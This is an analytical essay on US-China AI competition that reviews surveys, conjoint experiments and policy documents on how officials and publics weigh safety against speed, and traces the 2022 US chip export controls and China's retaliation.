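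The other two rows don't support a ranking. Legislators could see more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons and still want their country to build them, and practitioners might be less keen on agreements if they heard the same objection the public did. Very general questions aren't much help either, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 96% of legislators said AI should be carefully managed, and in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Americans rated all 13 listed challenges as important.

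A better comparison with the public is possible for state legislators. Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions exactly from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022). *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* reports that survey of 3,524 American adults. Differences in wording wouldn't affect a comparison of the two groups' answers to those questions, but the low response rate among legislators would still be a problem.

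Official policy may differ more from both groups' views than the groups' views differ from each other. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). Alignment here means that an AI system does what its makers intend. Few practitioners felt that strongly about speed, although nearly half of those with government experience had served in the department. Many of them may have left before the current administration, and political leaders set a department's priorities regardless of what its staff think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an experiment in seven countries, similarly concludes that current policy often differs from public preferences.

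### Asking officials about tension directly

Of these questions, IST's question on acceptable risk comes closest to measuring what officials would accept in exchange for the lead, but it concerned the risk of catastrophe rather than international tension. A question about tension could name a particular step. For example, researchers could ask officials whether they would support tighter chip controls that added a year to the American lead but raised the chance of a military crisis over Taiwan from 10% to 12%. They could vary the added lead and the added risk at random to find the point at which officials stop supporting the controls.

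Without answers like that, the 54% who expect more escalation could include both people who support tough measures against China and think the extra danger is worth it, and people who oppose the measures because of the danger. The figure does make it less likely that officials with this background would cause tension simply because they hadn't foreseen it. That may not be true of the people who sign export controls, who could know much less about AI than IST's respondents.

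Serving officials, unlike ordinary citizens, also have a strategic reason to avoid the question. If they said how much risk of war they would accept for a lead in AI, China could use the answer to judge how hard to push. IST reduced this problem by keeping individual responses confidential, but even an anonymous average would be useful to a rival. Officials' decisions may therefore be better evidence of the risk they would accept than their survey answers.

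## How do people in China and other countries see the same choice?

American officials often justify developing AI quickly by saying that China won't be careful with it. Researchers have asked people in China, the United States and elsewhere some of the same questions, which partly tests that claim. Chinese people want AI regulated at least as much as Americans do, but they care much less about whether the rules favour safety or innovation.

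### Choosing between pairs of proposals

In December 2025 two political scientists at Swedish universities surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports what they found using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. One sample pair looked like this:

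| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| **Who develops the rules** | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| **Level** | National | International |

Someone who wants both safety and international rules can't have both here, so they have to decide which matters more.

A computer set each proposal's features at random, so proposals to promote safety and proposals to promote innovation were equally likely to come from governments or firms, and to be national or international. Across the seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, and the purpose must be the reason for that difference. People chose international proposals over national ones by only three percentage points.

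The averages hide large differences between countries. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second:

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | 7 | −3 |
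| Brazil | 9 | 5 | −3 |
| India | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| China | 1 | −4 | 10 |

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* says that citizens in all seven countries put safety first, but this overstates the evidence for China and India. Both results are statistically significant in the unweighted samples, but neither is when the researchers weight the samples to match each country's population. Weighting hardly affects how China compares with the United States. The weighted Chinese estimate has a margin of error of about one and a half points, so even the top of its range is below three points, far short of the American figure.

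Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, with an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 in the United States. They wanted the government to make the rules, and preferred that each country set its own.

A poll that offered only proposals like the two above would have made Chinese and American opinion look alike. Against a randomly drawn alternative, Americans would choose the first an estimated 60% of the time and the second 40%, and Chinese respondents would choose them 58% and 42% of the time. But safety accounts for 17 points of the gap between the two proposals in the US and only about one point in China, where most of the gap comes from wanting government rather than companies in charge.

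### Why does safety matter less in China?

The researchers suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology. Another likely reason is that Chinese respondents see less danger. They were the most optimistic of the seven publics about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, and people who see AI as risky favour safety more strongly. Chinese respondents might also assume that the government will keep AI under control whatever a proposal is for, and so think innovation is what needs support.

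Carelessness is a less likely explanation. People who click at random make every preference look smaller, but 69% of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, compared with 57% of Americans. Carelessness could explain more of the result in India, where only 47% passed.

The two countries that lead in AI are also the two that don't prefer international rules, which makes their reluctance easier to interpret. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion often follows a country's competitive position. The American result also fits the near-even split that Fox News found on coordinating AI regulation with other countries.

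Averaged over all seven countries, respondents preferred international rules to national ones most strongly for warfare, by five points, compared with about two points for policing and the workplace. Yet Chinese respondents clearly preferred national rules even for warfare, and Americans had no clear preference. That is discouraging for arms control, since an agreement on military AI would achieve little without these two countries. But the international rules in the experiment were agreed by many countries, and someone could dislike those and still support a narrow deal between the United States and China.

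People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety about nine points less than people with none of these. If officials resemble this group, they may be less cautious than the public, as the American security practitioners seemed to be. But the gap may partly reflect nationality, because the group probably includes many people from India and China, the two countries where safety mattered least to respondents. The survey classed 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents as having high incomes, compared with 13% of Americans.

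None of the proposals mentioned a rival or a lead in AI. Someone who chooses innovation may want better medicine and not care about beating anyone, so the experiment is better evidence of attitudes to safety than of willingness to accept tension.

### Who supports military AI?

Military AI bears more directly on international tension. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as one they had expected.

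Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to an autonomous defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people rated non-lethal uses as more appropriate than lethal ones, and the autonomous system as the least appropriate. Americans gave satellite analysis an average of 5.2 and the autonomous system 4.3. Britain was the only country where the autonomous system scored below 4, the middle of the scale. Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan, where the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was also smaller.

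These scores look more permissive than the results of Gallup's poll, in which more Americans opposed autonomous weapons than supported them. This may be because Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, or because respondents could say they were unable to judge, as about a fifth of Americans did for this item.

Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Beliefs about AI in general mattered most. On seven-point scales, each extra point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI.

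Hawkish views came next, at 0.17 points. To measure them, Jungherr and colleagues asked people, for example, whether war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests and whether their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics. A person who scores 6 for hawkishness would, on average, support military AI about 0.7 points more than an otherwise similar person who scores 2. The same four-point difference in beliefs about AI's benefits goes with 1.8 points more support.

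Moral objections to machines that kill without human control were almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but they did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who hold these objections apparently don't extend them to software that analyzes satellite images.

Distrust of China didn't predict support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. Distrust of Russia did in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but only slightly. The researchers hadn't planned this country-by-country analysis, so it deserves less weight than their main results. Still, it suggests that Americans who support military AI do so mainly because they like the technology or accept the use of force. But the questions were about whether particular uses were appropriate, and a question about building more military AI than China might have revealed fear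 of China more clearly.

### Fearing AI and still wanting the army to have it

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each extra point of perceived risk. The researchers had expected these people to oppose it. The estimate compares people who are alike in the other respects measured, including how much benefit they expect from AI.

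The researchers offer two explanations. Some people may reason that if AI is dangerous and rivals are building it anyway, their own army needs it too. This is another example of the security dilemma, and it would fit the views of Americans who want autonomous weapons only if another country builds them first. Alternatively, people who rate AI as very risky may simply think it is important, and therefore that an army should have it.

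Another possibility is that some people give high scores to almost anything. The questions on AI's risks and on confidence in the international order both asked people how much they agreed with a series of statements, and higher scores on each were associated with more support for military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. A habit of agreeing could explain both results, though the survey can't show which explanation is right.

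If the security-dilemma explanation is correct, public fear of AI won't reliably restrain an arms race. In the seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as risky wanted regulation to put safety first. The same fear could therefore lead someone to support both strict rules for AI at work and more AI in the army, so campaigners who warn about AI's dangers might win support for workplace rules without reducing support for military AI. But each survey took place at a single point in time, so neither can show how people's views change when they become more afraid.

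### Elite Chinese students on working with America

The most direct Chinese evidence on cooperation with the United States comes from students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed, 26% agreed and 14% were neutral or uncertain.

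People tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so a majority that disagrees is fairly convincing. But one student may disagree because they think cooperation would make AI safe, and another because they expect unsafe AI whether or not the countries cooperate. The question also didn't cover what China should give up to get cooperation, so a student could call cooperation essential and expect America to make all the concessions.

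Eighty percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% were worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 35% supported one. In American polls on similar questions in 2023, 51% to 61% were in favour, depending on the pollster and the wording. When students ranked the risks of AI, increased political tension came fourth overall, behind surveillance, misinformation and threats to humanity's existence.

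About 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although most were optimistic about it. The later seven-country experiment found a similar result, so wanting regulation and welcoming AI seem to go together in China.

Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to China as a whole. Students at these universities know more about AI than most people and may have more contact with foreigners. Their views are of more interest for what they suggest about future officials, since many graduates will become influential, but a 20-year-old's opinion is weak evidence of what that person will do in a ministry 20 years later.

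### Can answers given in China be trusted?

People who fear the state may tell a pollster what the state would like to hear. Corvino and Li kept responses anonymous, but students had to give an ID from the messaging app WeChat to be paid, so a cautious student might not have trusted the promise of anonymity. The answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States are the most open to doubt, because both match the government's stated preferences. The students' doubts about a pause and lack of worry about extinction are probably more reliable, since those questions were less political.

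In the United States, where people can speak freely, a 2022 poll found 82% support for government regulation of AI, close to the 85% among the Chinese students. Fear of the authorities could have contributed to the Chinese figure, but it isn't needed to explain it.

Respondents can answer more safely in the seven-country experiment because each choice mixes three features. Someone who picks a proposal led by companies might have picked it for its purpose, so no single answer reveals much about them. Chinese respondents also didn't simply repeat the official line, since they preferred national rules while Beijing publicly calls for global AI governance. But their strongest preference was for government control, which is what someone worried about giving the wrong answer would choose.

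Another problem is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they tend to give higher ratings rather than because they were more enthusiastic. This may partly explain China's high average for regulation. Forced choices avoid the problem, so the weak preference for safety is more trustworthy than China's first place in support for regulation.

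The surveys also used online panels, which miss people who are rarely online. The Chinese data still cast doubt on the idea that ordinary Chinese people want AI without rules, but nobody asked respondents how much tension they would accept for a lead.

### National strength and global governance

In documents about the economy, Chinese officials describe AI as a source of national strength. The State Council's 2017 plan did this, and in July 2024 a decision by the Communist Party's leadership treated AI as one of eight technologies critical to "Chinese-style modernization". When officials address other countries, they talk about shared rules. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety, the following month.

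Sceptics reply that China's industrial policy doesn't match its diplomacy. Corvino and Li provide some evidence for this. The government gave leading Chinese AI developers resources to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but as of 2024 it hadn't made major investments in safety research. China was also already building AI into its air defences. Because China is behind, it has an interest in rules that slow the leader down, so it gives up little by calling for global governance.

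This is a good reason not to treat the speeches as proof of restraint. They may be sincere, because a government can subsidise an industry and still want to limit its dangers. The 2024 decision that promoted AI also called for a system to oversee its safety. Better evidence of restraint would be China giving up something valuable, such as a military use of AI, to get an agreement.

Xiao, at Tsinghua University, argues against describing AI as a race. In Xiao's view, the language feeds mistrust and makes cooperation politically harder, because anyone who proposes it seems to be conceding an advantage. Xiao also considers the description inaccurate, because supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders, so one country's progress often helps the other. Xiao accepts that competition will continue but wants governments to manage shared risks separately, starting with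 small steps such as technical exchanges on how to evaluate safety.

The claim about the political downside is plausible, because American politicians who favour talks with China have to explain why they aren't giving away the lead. The claim about interdependence is weaker, because a country can depend on foreign researchers and still lose a war to a rival with better AI. Separating risk from competition would also be hard in practice, because testing whether a model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack reveals how capable the model is, which is what a competitor wants to know.

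Xiao doesn't test whether race language causes mistrust. People who already distrust a country may instead be more likely to say they are racing it. The essay says that race talk affects both countries but doesn't discuss how China's own plans, which mention a "first-mover advantage", might sound in Washington.

### Does each side understand the other?

Many Americans seem to be wrong in thinking that China is ahead in AI. Whether they are right that China will be reckless depends on whom they mean by China. The Chinese public wants rules for AI, and most of the elite students thought safety required working with the United States. But Chinese respondents showed little preference for safety over innovation, so there is little sign of public pressure on Beijing to slow down.

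Chinese officials would misjudge the American public if they relied on its government's statements. The White House talks of "global dominance", but the public prefers safety by a wide margin. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that, of the eight combinations of features, the one closest to current American policy was the least popular across the seven countries. Corvino and Li also cite a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 59% of Americans supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% didn't.

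None of these researchers asked people in one country what they thought people in the other wanted, so the size of the misunderstanding is unknown. Two countries that would both rather not have AI weapons may build them anyway if each overestimates the chance that the other will.

Correcting what the two publics believe about each other might not prevent this, because governments build the weapons. A Chinese planner who learned that most Americans favour caution would still have to plan for an administration that doesn't. The same is true of an American planner who reads that Chinese students want to cooperate.

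## Does talk of a race lead officials to accept more risk?

Some officials who call AI a race accept risks and give the race as their reason. It is much harder to show that they would have been more careful if nobody had called it a race. They might take the same risks because China really is close behind, because they were already hawkish, or because companies have lobbied them.

### How race talk could raise the risk

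Critics of race framing make several arguments that fit together into a process with five steps:

1. Officials count any gain by the rival as a loss for their own country.
2. Restraint looks like surrender.
3. People who urge caution have to prove that it is worth the delay, while people who urge speed don't have to prove anything.
4. Decisions move to security agencies.
5. Critics fall silent, because objecting looks disloyal.

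Officials often talk as if a Chinese gain were an American loss. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as a rare case of agreement between the parties. Officials apparently think this way in private too, not just when speaking to voters. After background conversations with senior Biden officials, Axios reporters wrote, in their own words, that "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

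The belief may still be wrong. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks, so the leader's discoveries often help its followers. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Officials also describe restraint as a kind of defeat. Vice President Vance has said that if America paused for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The clearest written example comes from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. The department issued three memos on AI on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Hegseth wrote that military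 AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He uses the race to justify accepting less reliable AI, and the Pentagon's claim that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment comes from the same memo.

Rendall and colleagues think some officials, if they had to choose, would risk everyone's death rather than lose. Talk of a race can make an ordinary decision, such as whether to spend another month on testing, look like that choice.

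But legislators can reject the race argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters warned was needed to keep the United States from losing to China. The ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the proposal as the high point of a dangerous way of thinking, but the ban's failure is also evidence that this thinking has limited influence.

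Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says the burden of proof has shifted, with many officials and companies now assuming that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. Few officials would say that outright, but Hegseth has come close. He said that barriers to progress, including testing and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also gave the department's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast its main projects deploy AI, with reports at least monthly after that. A manager who skips a test will look better on those measures, and the added risk won't count against the manager unless it leads to an accident. This is good evidence about one department but shows little about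 civilian ones.

The evidence that decisions are moving to security agencies is weaker. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, but the Pentagon can buy more AI without taking decisions away from anyone else. The Commerce Department still administers the chip controls. Under President Trump, influence seems to have moved towards investors at least as much as towards the military. Several of his senior AI appointees came from technology companies and investment firms, including Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

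Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". In spring 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" after he called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. American talk of a race may also hinder critics in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

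Those reports describe pressure, which doesn't always silence critics. Sanders made his case in public, and in May 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Officials may be more likely to fit criticism into their existing strategy than to suppress it. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI policy, credits advocates of AI ethics with "remarkable success" in getting attention, but finds that policymakers added ethics to a strategy that was still about competition. A dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, similarly concludes that attention to ethics was partly superficial.

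### Is the talk itself a hazard?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. It warns of incentives to cut corners on safety and of a higher risk of conflict. The narrative could do harm even if nobody were racing, because a government that hears its rival is racing may start to race too, and the rival will see that and do the same.

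Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They say talk of a race can create a security dilemma, and each round of spending then looks like proof that the race was already real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says such talk divides people into an in-group and an out-group, which makes research groups less likely to cooperate across borders.

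Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding made a narrower complaint in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their 2018 review of *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They thought Lee exaggerated China's strengths. For example, analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese chip fund as a sign of China's edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung spent on its chip business in 2017 alone. Lee warned against treating AI as a zero-sum contest, but that did little to change how people read the book. The Economist summarised its thesis in a headline as "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail".

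Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that a Cold War mindset would lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. They accepted that the United States should fund research and stop illicit technology transfer, but wanted it to act on solid intelligence instead of "fear and speculation". They were arguing against misjudging China, which better information would help prevent. But Chinese developers have closed most of the gap in model quality since 2018, so better information would probably have worried American officials more in 2026 than in 2018.

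Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race needs more than one participant, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that the American story makes cooperation with China harder just when China wants it.

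This is a strong argument against the claim that China is running a crash programme to build AGI, but a weaker one against worrying about China in general. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious but shows some interest. A Chinese lead in military AI could also threaten other countries even without AGI, and an official who worries about Chinese cyberattacks isn't necessarily mistaken. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises the American strategy of maximum speed but still calls the competition real and the risks genuine.

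These critics rely mainly on documents, history and reasoning. They make it plausible that talk of a race leads officials to accept more risk, but measuring how much more would take an experiment.

### What legislators clicked on

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning six versions of the email. Each version presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

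The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link to read more, and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. (Schiff and Schiff give 30% for stories in a later article for the London School of Economics.) These increases are proportional, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the basic email, a 34% rise would mean 13 or 14.

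Legislators in both parties showed no detectable difference in interest between emails about competition and emails about ethics. At state level, the experiment therefore doesn't support Samm Sacks's remark to Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But state legislators don't make foreign policy, and the emails went out before ChatGPT was released. The competition emails covered the economy as well as geopolitics, so they weren't purely about beating a rival.

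Clicks don't show whether legislators will accept more risk. A legislator who opens a story about China may want to outspend China, negotiate with it, or have something to say at a public meeting. Two emails could get the same number of clicks but leave readers with opposite views on how much danger to accept. The experiment therefore shows that race framing isn't needed to get legislators' attention, but it doesn't show how the framing affects their judgement.

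Offices in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage. If framing does affect officials' judgement, the effect may be strongest among those who are new to the subject and undecided.

### Falling behind in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) measured risk-taking, though not by officials. Participants played in pairs, and each repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

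The researchers gave each pair of players a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. When a player was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8.

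The paper's title attributes risk-taking to falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players also weren't assigned to be ahead or behind. They often fell behind because they had played Safe, so the two groups already differed.

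Everyone in this experiment was in a race and read the same kind of description of it, so the results show how people behave in a race but not how being told they are in one affects them. Players also bore the risks they took, whereas an official who approves unsafe AI mostly endangers other people. The results still fit the survey evidence that many Americans would support AI weapons only if a rival built them first.

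### Would officials take the same risks anyway?

Officials may be responding to China's progress rather than to talk of a race. Abiri reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which is enough to worry officials on its own. But at least one important decision doesn't fit this explanation well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. Chinese progress was already visible by then, since DeepSeek had released a strong model the month before. However, Trump's adviser David Sacks later defended the decision by saying that R1 showed Trump had been right, and R1 could hardly have caused a decision made on the day it was released.

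The same episode suggests that race talk by itself does not make officials accept unsafe AI. Biden's officials were preoccupied with beating China, yet his order required companies to report on safety. Trump's officials used the same framing and scrapped the order. The two administrations also drew opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. Race framing may increase the overall risk that officials accept, but it does not explain which risks they choose.

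Officials' existing attitudes may also explain how much risk they accept. When state legislators answered a question on autonomous weapons in 2021, Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to say the risks outweighed the benefits. All of them had read the same warning about a "reckless arms race", so the wording can't explain that difference. The 2018 experiment on the public also found that adding a nationalist text didn't raise support for military AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how people who want to influence AI policy strategically promote economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of the issue.

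Lobbying may also explain why officials talk of a race and why they accept more risk. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's submission for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, even looser copyright rules. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

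Lobbying is only partly a rival explanation, though. If an official reads Wang's advertisement and becomes willing to accept more danger, then race framing caused the change and a company paid for it. The framing makes no difference only if the official would have accepted the danger anyway, for the sake of donations or jobs. Companies that spend this much on the message presumably think it works, but they could be wrong or could be aiming at voters.

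On this evidence, talk of a race probably does more to help officials defend risks they already wanted to take than to change the minds of cautious ones. That could still matter a great deal, because an official who wants to cut safety testing needs allies, and "we can't let China win" may persuade colleagues who would reject the argument that testing is expensive.

### An experiment that could settle it

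A better study would test the effect of race language separately from the effect of how close China is. Researchers could give officials a briefing on a proposed step, such as releasing a military AI system two months early with less testing. Half would read that America is in a race it must win, and half would read the same facts in neutral language. Half of each group, chosen at random, would read that China is three months behind, and the rest would read that it is two years behind. Everyone would then give the highest chance of a serious accident they would accept. A second version could ask about the chance of a military crisis instead, since someone may tolerate one danger and not the other.

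If officials are responding to the threat from China, their answers should depend on how close China is in AI. If they are responding to talk of a race, their answers should change with the wording even when China's position stays the same. Officials who had already made up their minds would barely change their answers in either case. To test the effect of lobbying, researchers could compare officials who have close ties to AI companies with those who don't.

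The main practical problem is finding enough officials. Suppose 50% would approve the early release after the neutral briefing and 60% after the race briefing. Researchers would need about 385 people for each briefing to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed only 111 practitioners. Splitting a group that size in half would reliably reveal only gaps of about 27 points or more. There are far more state legislators, but few answer surveys. Asking each official about several proposals would help.

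Even a well-run experiment could measure only the effect of one more briefing. American officials have been hearing about a race with China since at least 2017, so if the briefing's wording made little difference, race talk might not affect them, or earlier talk may already have done so.

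## What tension have governments accepted in practice?

Governments rarely say how much tension they would accept for a lead in AI, but their decisions give some idea. The best documented of these concern AI chips. Since October 2022, two American administrations have restricted chip sales to China, China has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need, and the United States has eased some of its controls. American officials knowingly accepted a lot of trade friction, but in 2025 they seem to have expected less than they got.

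### What the 2022 controls banned

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued new rules on advanced chips and the means of making them. The main restrictions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One of the office's senior officials, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gives the exact limits for chips. Exporters now needed a licence to send China:

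- chips that could do more than 300 trillion operations a second and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second
- parts for supercomputers capable of at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second
- equipment for factories that make advanced processors or memory chips
- parts that China could use to build such equipment itself

American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help run those factories. The controls covered chips made abroad with American technology, so Chinese companies couldn't escape the rules by having a Taiwanese factory make their chips.

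Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. They promised case-by-case decisions on applications from allied companies with factories in China.

BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used these technologies to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. In a briefing six days later, Kendler said the measures were also meant to maintain "as large of a lead as possible", the goal Sullivan had announced the month before. She gave AI as her main example.

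### Did officials expect China to retaliate?

On the eve of the announcement, a senior official warned reporters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined in, according to the website Prasashan. The official also saw a risk to American technology leadership if foreign competitors could keep selling to China. That warning was about losing business to other countries, not angering China. But officials knew China might retaliate. They said some allies wanted similar controls but held back because they feared China's response, the NZ Herald reported.

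In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), held three weeks after the announcement, a reporter asked Estevez, who ran BIS, what countermoves he anticipated from China. Estevez said he didn't "want to conjecture", but he hoped China would take into account that the restrictions were targeted. He also said that his office did "not balance trade with national security" and that nobody had ever asked him to. He said harm to China's economy could be a consideration, but national security would trump it.

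Estevez accepted tension without setting a limit on it, so the decision is poor evidence of how much tension he thought the lead was worth. He might have done the same whether he expected a diplomatic protest or a trade war. Others in the government may have weighed the consequences more carefully before the rules came out.

He had thought harder about whether the controls would push China to make its own chips, a risk that officials foresaw when they went ahead. He said he wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity, and that BIS had restricted parts for chipmaking equipment to slow China down. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* also predicted that Beijing would try harder to achieve self-reliance, because the controls would confirm its belief that the United States wanted to block China's rise.

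American officials did try to limit the offence by letting China continue to make and buy older chips, such as those in cars and washing machines. But the restricted chips matter far beyond the army. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, told Palmer (2023) in *'An Act of War'*, "We said there are key tech areas that China should not advance in," and pointed out that future economic growth depends on the same areas. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to hold back their whole economy, even if American officials cared only about weapons.

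The controls also had costs at home. In *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, Steinfeld (2025) writes that the Biden administration appeared "willing to accept some costs" to the American chip industry for the sake of security. He thinks this was a bad bargain because the controls work against their own goals, but that criticism doesn't contradict the evidence that the administration was willing to accept those costs.

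### China's slow reply

China did little at first. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* describes China's response in the first few months as far from equivalent to the American measures. One reason is that China had been working on self-reliance since April 2018, when earlier American export controls convinced its leaders that they needed it. As late as April 2023, the Associated Press reported that China was struggling to retaliate (McDonald 2023, *China struggles to retaliate against U.S. chip controls*).

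An official who watched those six months could have concluded that the controls were cheap. China's later steps were much more serious:

| Date | What China did | What the United States had just done |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Banned chips made by Micron, an American company, from critical infrastructure | Imposed the October 2022 controls, seven months earlier |
| August 2023 | Put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | No single trigger |
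| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Announced more chip controls the day before |
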